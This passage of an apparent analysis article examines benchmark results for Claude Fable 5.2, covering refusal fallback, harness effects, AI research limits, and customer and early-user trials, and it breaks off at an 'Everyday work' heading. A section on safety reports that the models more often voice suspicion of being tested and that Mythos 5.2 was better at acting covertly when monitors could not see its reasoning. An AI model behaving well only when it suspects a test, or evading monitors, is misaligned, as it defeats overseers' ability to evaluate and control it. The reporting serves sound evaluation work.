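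Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5 uses a third unit, sessions, and is below 5%. It covers ordinary customers, who presumably ask far fewer questions about viruses and toxins than an academic exam contains.

### Three ways to treat a refusal

A tester whose question trips the safeguards can count the refusal as a failure, let the substitute answer, or try to separate the tasks that Fable completed by itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results for Fable 5 under each approach:

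| Test of Fable 5 | Substitute allowed | Refusals count as failures | Tasks Fable completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

Counting refusals as failures measures what a customer gets from Fable with no backup, and it gives the lowest score. The effect depends almost entirely on the subject. On the Vals Index, which covers economically useful work, Fable 5 lost only 0.22 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, it lost 37.6 points and fell from second place to 94th. This rule lowers a score only on questions the substitute had answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA questions. Its GPQA score of 55.56% is therefore a very poor measure of how much science the model knows.

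Artificial Analysis allows the substitute, so its score measures the product that a customer with fallback switched on receives. Because the substitute is weaker, the score is usually a little lower than the underlying model could have achieved, by an amount that depends on the substitute. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5, one of the two substitutes for Fable 5.1, as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. In September, Opus 5 scored only three points below Fable 5.1 on the index.

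The Humanity's Last Exam result shows how much the safeguards and fallback affected the score. Fable 5 scored 53%, with fallback to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 scored just under 46% on the whole test. If it did equally well on the flagged questions, it contributed about 4 of Fable 5's 53 points. Without those points, Fable 5 would have scored about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had answered every question itself and done as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 54%.

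Scoring only the tasks that Fable completed alone comes closest to measuring the underlying model. But if the flagged questions were harder than average, dropping them makes the test easier and the model look better than it is, so testers need to score its rivals on the same reduced set. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic tasks, did this. On the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, it scored 22.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%. On all tasks, with the substitute's work included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%, a gap of two points instead of one.

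This separation also takes more work because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch only as a separate entry in the log, not in the answer itself. A tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable with everything.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the private test questions.

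### What this could mean for the 65

This rough calculation, which is not the company's, assumes that Fable 5.2's safeguards tripped as often as Fable 5's did: on 9% of the questions in HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and in 20.9% of the attempts on the two Terminal-Bench tests. The last column shows the share of the whole index that a substitute would then have handled, at least in part.

| Component | Weight | Assumed fallback | Share of the index affected |
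|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 20.9% | 2.1% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 9% | 0.9% |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | 9% | 0.9% |
| **Total** | | | **7.0%** |

The two Terminal-Bench tests account for three-quarters of the total, although their flagged tasks would make up only about 28 of the more than 5,000 tasks in the index. A single fallback rate for all tasks, like the 8% for Fable 5, would therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the score. Separate rates for each test would be much more useful.

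If Artificial Analysis had counted refusals as failures, Fable 5.2 would have lost any points it earned on that 7%. At a success rate of about 60%, that is a little over 4 points, which would lower its score to about 61 and put GPT-6.2 Astra first at 62. Under this scoring, Fable 5.2 would lose its three-point lead if the safeguards affected more than about 5% of the index. This estimate leaves Astra's score unchanged and doesn't account for how often OpenAI's own safeguards intervened.

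The safeguards probably lowered Fable 5.2's score very little. If Opus 5.5 was the substitute, it scored an average of nearly 8 percentage points lower than Fable on the relevant tests, and 7% of 8 points is about half a point. An older substitute, such as Opus 4.8, would have lowered the score more. Either way, Fable 5.2 came first because Artificial Analysis doesn't penalise a blocked question when a second Claude model can answer it, not because another model helped it.

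I think that rule is right for a buyer who can switch fallback on, because it reflects what the buyer will get. But the substitute might answer nearly all of a biology laboratory's questions, so the laboratory should look at the substitute's science scores instead of Fable's.

Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time. Stricter classifiers would send more questions to the substitute and looser ones fewer, so the same test could later give a different score even if Fable 5.2 hadn't changed.

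### Mythos 5.2 without Fable's safeguards

Testing Mythos 5.2 would be the obvious way to measure the underlying model, but no independent benchmark score for it seems to be public. The same was true of Mythos 5 in June, because testers had no general access to it.

According to Mowshowitz, the system card includes a report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities by METR, an independent organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, and a section on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These outside risk assessments help determine whether the model is safe to release, but they don't provide a score to compare with Fable's 65.

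Anthropic's comparison of the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is consistent with the estimate of a small effect. Fable 5 was only slightly behind on almost all the coding tests in the system card, which attributed the difference to fallback rather than ability.

### The limit on AI research

Anthropic has also said it limited the 5.2 models' skills in AI research. How it did so is less clear than for Fable 5, where it tried two methods.

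At first, when a user asked Fable 5 for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the software that trains a model across many computers, Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse. *Behold Mythos!* lists the techniques: altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it worked, or lightly retraining the model. Anthropic did not notify users when it did this. After criticism, it changed the safeguard to send these requests to an Opus model and recorded the change in a revision to the system card.

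The first method, in which the developer secretly weakens an answer, was much worse for testers than fallback. A tester will record the poor result as the model's real ability and has no way to correct for it. Fallback leaves a record, so the tester can count the affected tasks and report them.

A limit on the 5.2 models could also come from training, if Anthropic left out material or exercises that build research skill. Such a limit would affect Mythos as well as Fable, and no setting could switch it off. Anthropic could more easily lift a limit in the safeguards for its own staff, who could keep using the full model for research.

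#### Why Anthropic would want a limit

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He added that Anthropic had already voluntarily taken first steps towards such a framework.

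Four days before the release of Fable 5.2, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

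The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

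The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than more computing power or other resources. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

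Part of the disagreement is about how to count. Under the policy, the total pace must have doubled and AI must be a plausible cause, and on that reading METR's central estimate meets both conditions. A stricter reader could count only AI's contribution. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is short of doubling.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the 5.2 models don't trigger its risk category for R&D acceleration. He tentatively accepts Anthropic's other main conclusions, including that the risk from misaligned behaviour is low.

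METR's publication can't have caused Anthropic to retrain Fable 5.2, since four days is far too short. But METR had been working with Anthropic since August, so the company could have known the likely findings well before it finished the model.

#### Whether the index would show it

None of the nine tests is specifically about AI research. The closest is Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes some tasks in training AI models. Even if a limit on research skills made Fable 5.2 fail five of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks that it would otherwise have passed, its index score would fall by only about 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

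A broader limit that weakened the model's programming or mathematics would be easier to detect. Fable 5.2's high scores in coding and science show no sign of one, although they can't show what it would have scored without the limit. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much Fable 5.2 could speed up AI development, and the 16-point rise since Fable 5.1 is little evidence of whether Anthropic's restraint worked.

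### Safety and the Intelligence Index

Two parts of the index reward caution. AA-Omniscience gives credit for not guessing, and AutomationBench-AA penalizes unwanted changes. Together these parts make up 10% of the total. They measure reliability in ordinary work, so a model could do well on both and still help a user plan a cyberattack.

The system card covers safety in far more detail than the index does. Mowshowitz goes through its sections on cheating during training, escapes from test environments, honesty, and resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. None of these results affects the model's index score of 65. A model released without safeguards would lose no points on the index, and it might gain slightly because no weaker model would answer in its place.

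Safety is also harder to test than ability. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), Anthropic said that both 5.2 models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested than any of its other recent models do. The company said this makes it harder to assess how they will behave in real use. This matters little for most of the index, because a physics question has the same answer whether or not the model suspects a test. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass a safety test and still be dangerous.

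The system card also reports that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier Claude models at acting covertly in several tests, particularly when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic considers the model's absolute performance on the newest of these tests low enough that monitoring should still catch harmful actions in high-stakes situations. The index score of 65 came from the same underlying model and would be the same whether or not that judgement is right.

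Artificial Analysis announced a separate Safety Index on 1 December, three weeks after it ranked Fable 5.2. The model's standing on that index is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's similarly named *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a different measure, in which experts give companies letter grades for their safety practices. A good grade there would be evidence of how Anthropic is run, but only indirect evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves.

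## What other independent tests found

Claude Fable 5.2 is also among the strongest models on tests outside the Intelligence Index, but it does not lead all of them. Its main rival is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days later and is second on the index. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, which of the two models scores higher depends on the software that connects each one to the test.

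### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. The games need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, declined to test Fable 5 in June because of Anthropic's data retention rules, but it has published results for Fable 5.2.

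ARC Prize uses two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and its moves back to the game. They differ in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that it must touch two switches to open a door. With the Standard harness, it must write this down or risk having to work it out again. With the Provider Adapter, it can still use its earlier reasoning.

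| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Fable 5.2's 79% comes from Mowshowitz. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that does not name the harness. The 97.7% is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, because it is far above Fable's Standard score and the same column gives Astra's Provider Adapter results. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%.

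Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points with one harness and trails by about 2 with the other. Fable's 79% and Astra's 100% are not comparable because they come from different harnesses, and the difference in software would look like a 21-point difference between the models.

#### How much the harness matters

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) gives that model's score and the total cost of the run at several effort levels:

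| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at max effort and by 60 at medium. It also cut the cost by a third at max and by more than half at medium. With the Standard harness, effort made a large difference, and the higher settings were cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves, so the harness called the model fewer times. With the adapter, medium effort was almost as good as max.

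Astra's higher score required both the model and the harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to the harness, which goes too far because the harness does not play the games. Astra still had to work out the rules, and it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Fable 5.2 gains about 19 points from the adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra gains about 30. Fable may be better at writing useful notes, or Astra may depend more on access to its earlier reasoning. Either way, Fable seems the safer choice for a company whose own software discards a model's reasoning between requests.

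#### Which harness is fairer

A similar dispute arose over an earlier pair of models. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 at 7.8%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 with OpenAI's latest API and two additional settings. François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, accepted general-purpose settings available to every API customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

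Chollet acknowledged that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. The Standard harness has the advantage of treating every model alike, but this can still penalise a model designed to work with its earlier reasoning available. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer gets from a well-built product.

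The best models are hard to rank with the adapter because their scores are now close to perfect. The top six in ARC Prize's table score between 96.4% and 100%. Fable 5.2 is fourth, 1.4 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That gap is weak evidence that Carbon is better, because GPT-6 Astra's score varied by 1.5 points between effort levels. The Standard harness leaves more room to tell these models apart.

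Purpose-built software can also get good results with far less computing power. Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the Standard harness. Tufa Labs' system runs offline, without access to a leading company's model. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the competition has its own evaluation and strict computing limits.

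#### What this means for the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also runs rival models in common software, so its approach is closer to the Standard harness. Five of the nine tests in the index involve long sessions with tools, and they make up 60% of the total weight. If better-suited software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on those tests by an average of 5 points more than Fable 5.2's, Fable's three-point lead would disappear.

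On ARC-AGI-3, the adapter raised Astra's score by 11 points more than it raised Fable's. The effect on the index would probably be smaller. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, the software keeps the full record of the session visible, so the model does not have to rely on its own notes. Still, running the index with each developer's recommended settings would be a useful check on a lead this small.

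### The older ARC tests

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use visual puzzles instead of games, and they give the model everything it needs from the start, so it does not have to explore. ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes the top models, since Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and several others all score 98.5%.

On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize lists these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
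| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% |

Fable 5.2 is fifth, though only 2 points behind the leader. It scored 3.8 points higher than Fable 5.1 but only half a point higher than Opus 5.5, which has half the list price. A buyer whose work resembles these puzzles would have little reason to pay more for Fable.

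### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which also combines many benchmarks into one scale, is the closest equivalent to the Intelligence Index. Its top two models are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The Intelligence Index has the same top two.

This is better evidence than another test by Artificial Analysis would be, because a different organisation produced it by statistically estimating each model's ability instead of taking a weighted average. If the two rankings use some of the same benchmarks, they are not completely independent, since a lucky result on a shared benchmark would help a model in both.

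The two methods can treat the same scores very differently, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. In an average, Fable 5.2's Standard lead of 8.7 points over GPT-6.2 Astra counts for about six times as much as its 1.4-point deficit to Gemini 4 Carbon in the results table. Under item response theory, a score of p on a test of difficulty b implies an ability θ. If the test's discrimination is 1, the formula is:

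θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, Fable's 79% and Astra's 70.3% become 1.32 and 0.86, so Fable leads by 0.46. Carbon's 99.1% and Fable's 97.7% become 4.69 and 3.76, so Fable trails by 0.93. Fable's gap with Carbon is smaller than its gap with Astra in percentage points but twice as large in log-odds, because Carbon made fewer than half as many errors as Fable.

The method also gives less weight to results near the ceiling. The information a question provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.166 at 79% but 0.022 at 97.7%, so Carbon's advantage over Fable is large but very uncertain. The calculation is an illustration, not Epoch AI's own, but it shows why two sound methods could rank close competitors differently. It is therefore reassuring that both methods have the same top two, though this does not settle which is better.

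#### Epoch AI's own work tasks

Epoch AI also tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. Hong reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Rankings compare models only with each other, so a model can lead every ranking and still fall short of that standard.

Epoch AI is a research organisation, so its tasks may be harder for AI, or less tolerant of mistakes, than work elsewhere. But it knows better than most testers what good work on these tasks looks like and what it would accept from its own staff. A company thinking of replacing or reassigning employees would learn more from running a test like this on its own work than from a three-point lead on an index.

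### Anthropic's own tests

One of the largest improvements in Anthropic's launch results is on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). Outsiders designed the test, but Vonk notes that Anthropic measured every result in the launch table itself, so the score is not independent confirmation.

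Chance cannot plausibly explain the 23-point gain. Even if the test had only 100 projects, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points. Mowshowitz concludes that Fable 5.2 can do important work that was previously impossible for AI. That is a reasonable reading, although the model still failed on more than half the projects.

The score also fits Epoch AI's finding. A model that completes two in five freelance projects can save a client a lot of money, but an employee with the same success rate would soon lose their job.

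Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 is more trustworthy than its comparisons with rival models, because it presumably ran both Fable models in similar software. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a rival model can score much lower in software that does not suit it. However, Anthropic and Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra within a point of each other on the coding test FrontierCode, which is some evidence that Anthropic measures rivals fairly.

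One of the two new Claude models leads on 13 of the table's 15 lines, by Franzen's count. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. That agrees with its strong coding results elsewhere, but the overall count flatters the model for several reasons:

- Anthropic chose the tests.
- Seven rows have no score for GPT-6 Astra or for Carbon, so Fable had one fewer rival to beat.
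- The cybersecurity and biology results in Fable's column belong to Mythos 5.2, which most customers cannot use.
- On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the developers used different tasks, which makes the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber less exact.
- GPT-6.2 Astra did not exist yet.

Vonk also points to a footnote where Anthropic says the new model finds software vulnerabilities about as well as Opus 5.5 in the company's own evaluations. The much higher counts elsewhere in the announcement come from one tester's audit.

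#### Robotics

Anthropic reports that scores in simulated robotics rose from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for Fable 5.2. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a two-armed robot using camera images, Fable also beat the other leading models Anthropic ran in the same harness and most AI systems built specifically for robots. On Artificial Analysis's robot-control test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable scored 75. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ and Anthropic published its comparison before that version of Astra came out.

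### Artificial Analysis's 3D test

AA-3D asks models to build interactive 3D scenes for the web. It has 55 tasks, and reviewers choose between two scenes without knowing which models made them. On 10 November, the ratings were as follows, according to EconoTimes:

| Model | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,271 | 1,246 to 1,297 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,204 | 1,176 to 1,232 |
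| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,202 | 1,174 to 1,231 |

Fable's interval does not overlap with either of the others, so its lead is probably real. A gap of 67 points means that reviewers should prefer its scene to Sonnet's about 60% of the time, though Sonnet costs much less.

GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place with 1,318. If its margin of error is similar to Fable's, the 47-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap implies that reviewers would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time.

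Artificial Analysis runs both AA-3D and the Intelligence Index, so AA-3D does not independently confirm Fable's first place. If the company's settings happened to favor one developer's models, they could skew both results. AA-3D does test a different kind of task, on which Fable 5.2 is now second.

### Where the tests agree and disagree

The dates below are those of the listing or publication, which may differ from the date of the test itself.

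| Test | Run by | Date (2026) | Fable 5.2 | Main rival | Does Fable lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC Prize | November | 79% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% | Yes, against Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | ARC Prize | 9–17 November | 97.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize | 9–17 November | 93.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | After 17 November | In the top two | GPT-6.2 Astra, in the top two | First or second |
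| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch AI | After 17 November | Below employee standard | GPT-6.2 Astra, also below | Neither passes |
| Remote Labor Index | Anthropic | 9 November | 41.3% | Fable 5.1, 17.9% | Yes, against Fable 5.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | Yes, before GPT-6.2 |
| AA-3D | Artificial Analysis | November | 1,271 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,318 | No, but it did at first |

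Fable 5.2 lost first place on AA-3D because of the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which also made Anthropic's comparisons with OpenAI out of date. That release doesn't explain the ARC results, because GPT-6 Astra, released in September, already had higher scores than Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 and on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter.

The harness accounts for the reversal between Fable and Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the other comparisons are uncertain because the models ran at different effort levels. In Anthropic's FrontierCode results, for example, Fable ran at xhigh and Carbon at medium, and GPT-6 Astra's scores with the Standard harness show that the choice between those two levels can make a 20-point difference on some tests.

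The type of task probably explains most of the remaining difference. Fable 5.2's strengths on the Intelligence Index include science and academic knowledge, while the ARC tests are designed not to require specialist knowledge, so more knowledge of physics or law doesn't raise a model's score on them. For a laboratory choosing a model for technical research, the index's science results are more relevant than ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant for software that has to learn the rules of an unfamiliar system by trial and error, provided the buyer uses the score from the harness closest to its own.

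## What named customers and early users reported

The claim that Jump Trading, Balyasny and Box use Fable 5.2 most likely comes from Anthropic, whose product page for the model has a "Hear from our customers" section. Mowshowitz also describes several waves of testimonials in the launch material. It is not clear what work each firm gave the model, what they compared it with, or whether they had it before 9 November. Their reported use is some evidence that businesses with demanding work find the model worth trying, but not of how well it performed.

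Early users who chose their own tasks give far more detail. Some got large, finished projects from a few sentences of instruction. For everyday work, Mowshowitz sees little reason to switch from the cheaper Opus 5.5.

### The three firms

Jump Trading is one of the world's biggest proprietary traders, meaning it trades with its own money. *Jump*, an older profile on the trade site Risk.net, describes a secretive Chicago firm whose founders avoid interviews and whose website is nearly empty. Such a firm is unlikely to publish details of a successful trading project, because competitors could copy the project. Jump has another interest in AI. According to McMurray in *The impending boom of compute trading markets*, in October it hired the founders of Itô Markets, a platform for trading time on AI chips, to run a new desk that trades computing power.

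Balyasny manages about $37 billion. McMurray reported in *Balyasny reshuffled its applied AI team* that the fund's chief AI officer, Charlie Flanagan, and the new head of research for its applied AI team both came from Google. The fund is also recruiting AI fellows, who spend a few months with the central AI team and then three months at a time with individual trading teams, building tools for a portfolio manager (McMurray, 2026, *Balyasny's new AI fellowship program could get you a job*).

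Any result from Balyasny would therefore reflect its specialists and their tools as well as the model. Changing only the software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points. A small fund without an AI team might get much less from Fable 5.2.

The fund's returns can't settle the question either. *Hedge fund Balyasny is closed to new money* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Balyasny lost 2.7% after fees in the year to October and another 3.4% before fees during October, all before Fable 5.2 existed. If returns recover next year, the cause could be the markets, the 212 investment staff the fund has added in two years, or the model.

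Box sells software for storing and managing companies' documents. The Intelligence Index test closest to this work is GDP.pdf, one of the tests with no published score for Fable 5.2. A comparison of Fable 5.2 with an older model on the kind of documents Box handles would therefore be especially useful, if it included the number of tasks and the marking rules.

Customer accounts matter most for finance, because none of the tests in the results table on Anthropic's product page is specifically about finance. Anthropic advertises the model as setting a new bar in "coding, finance, and the sciences", and says on the page that it catches subtle edge cases and builds reports that could take a week of effort. The coding and science claims come with scores and named rivals, so readers can check them against outside tests, but the page's only support for the finance claim is Anthropic's description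 and its customers' word.

### What a testimonial can show

A testimonial can describe work that no benchmark covers. For example, a trading firm's data and research code are private, so no outside tester can measure how a model performs on them. If the firm reports that the model found an error its staff had missed, that shows the model has done so at least once in a real business.

Customer quotes don't show how often the model delighted the firms that tried it, because the developer chooses which customers to quote and has no reason to include the disappointed ones. Suppose that 50 firms try a model that is no better than the last one, and each has a 10% chance of being delighted by luck. The chance that at least three are delighted is about 89%. A model that delighted every firm would also produce three quotes, so three quotes barely distinguish a great model from a mediocre one. The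 number of firms that tried the model would be much more informative than another quote.

Users have also praised competing models. In *The ex-Citadel Securities and Tower Research traders that left for fintech*, McMurray quotes Annanay Kapila, a former trader who founded the exchange QFEX, as saying he had "never seen any model be able to do quant research as well as Astra". (Quant research uses mathematics and data to find profitable trades.) Kapila also said that QFEX made more money in the first 12 days of October than in the 12 months to the end of August.

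This testimonial at least includes a number and a baseline, but it only compares QFEX with itself at a different time. The firm may have been growing quickly anyway, or October may have been an unusually good month for its strategies. Kapila also made the remark before Fable 5.2 came out, so it isn't evidence of which of the two models is better at quant research now.

The wording of the launch statements may not be the customers' own. Mowshowitz writes that they "are still AI-written", although he finds them scarier and more substantial than they used to be. He offers no proof, and style alone is weak evidence of who wrote something. If he is right, only the factual claims are useful, such as a statement that a job took two days instead of ten, which would be equally informative whoever drafted it. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its headline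 from a line of praise for the model, which would mean little if a language model chose the words.

A customer could produce much better evidence for little money. Balyasny, for example, could give 40 real research questions to both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, then ask portfolio managers to pick the better report in each pair without knowing which model wrote it. If the models were equally good, Fable would win 26 or more of the 40 comparisons only about 4% of the time. At the index's average cost per task, Fable's half of the experiment would cost roughly $1,100.

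### Mollick's trials

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, used Fable 5.2 before its release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) concludes that the model is "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs taken as a whole. He calls the model "jagged" because it is an expert at some parts of a task and well below human level at others.

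He first asked the model for the most impressive thing he could show his readers. It wrote code that produced a video with a twist ending, without any feedback from him. He rates the result as the work of a human expert.

The next task was to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Mollick couldn't find any public instructions for this. Fable 5.2 studied the code of the keyboard's two apps and learned how to change the key colours and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, which worked on the first try.

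The business task was harder to judge. Mollick asked for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments were planning. Fable read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

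Mollick says he would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had submitted it. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, because he worried that customers would pay for something poor. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet. The trial shows that Fable can research and write a good business plan, but it did not test whether Fable can run a business.

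Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, with notes drawn from Auden's criticism. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and neither he nor the other AI models he used to check it found a major error.

The first version was accurate but dull, and Mollick called it "a brutal slog". The second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also gave confident readings of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. This seriously limits unsupervised work, because someone who knows less about poetry might have published the bad readings.

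He also asked for original research on an open question in entrepreneurship, and Mowshowitz calls the result interesting and useful.

These trials are better evidence than testimonials because Mollick describes the failures and links to much of the work, so readers can judge it for themselves. But repeating them is expensive. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) wrote that he found the demonstration convincing but had to rely on Mollick's honesty, because he couldn't afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time.

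The trials also don't show how much of this is new. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (June 2026), Mollick called Fable 5 a very real leap over every model he had used. In *The Overhang* (September 2026), he judged that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could already do weeks of human work reliably with proper guidance. His example for Fable 5.1 was a 3D reconstruction of the novelist Umberto Eco's library. The model worked from videos, photographs and two catalogues, and placed about 5,000 identified books on the shelves. The Auden site is a similar feat of research and design. Without giving Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 the same task, nobody can tell whether either would have done it about as well.

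### The same game in June and November

Lex Toumbourou, a blogger with early access to the model, had tried the same task before. His young nephew wanted a fighting game for his birthday and had drawn five heroes, twelve villains and the outline of a story. Toumbourou built a version in June using Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a ready-made template. He says it worked but wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes.

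In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, Toumbourou (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made a complete game with several levels from the drawings in one attempt. He finds it a lot of fun, and anyone can play it online. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between the two attempts, and one of those might have managed it too. The template may also have held back the June version. Still, the improvement over five months is easier to see than the index scores of 64.9 and 65 would suggest.

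A short prompt can lead to a large, expensive job. TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 cria shooter inspirado em Gears of War* (2026) describes a playable shooting game that Fable 5.2 made from three lines of instructions, reportedly using 8.63 billion tokens. That is about 30% of the tokens Artificial Analysis used to run the entire index. At list prices, the game would have cost about $1,700 even if every token were repeated text billed at the lowest cache price. New input and output would have raised the cost.

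### Everyday work

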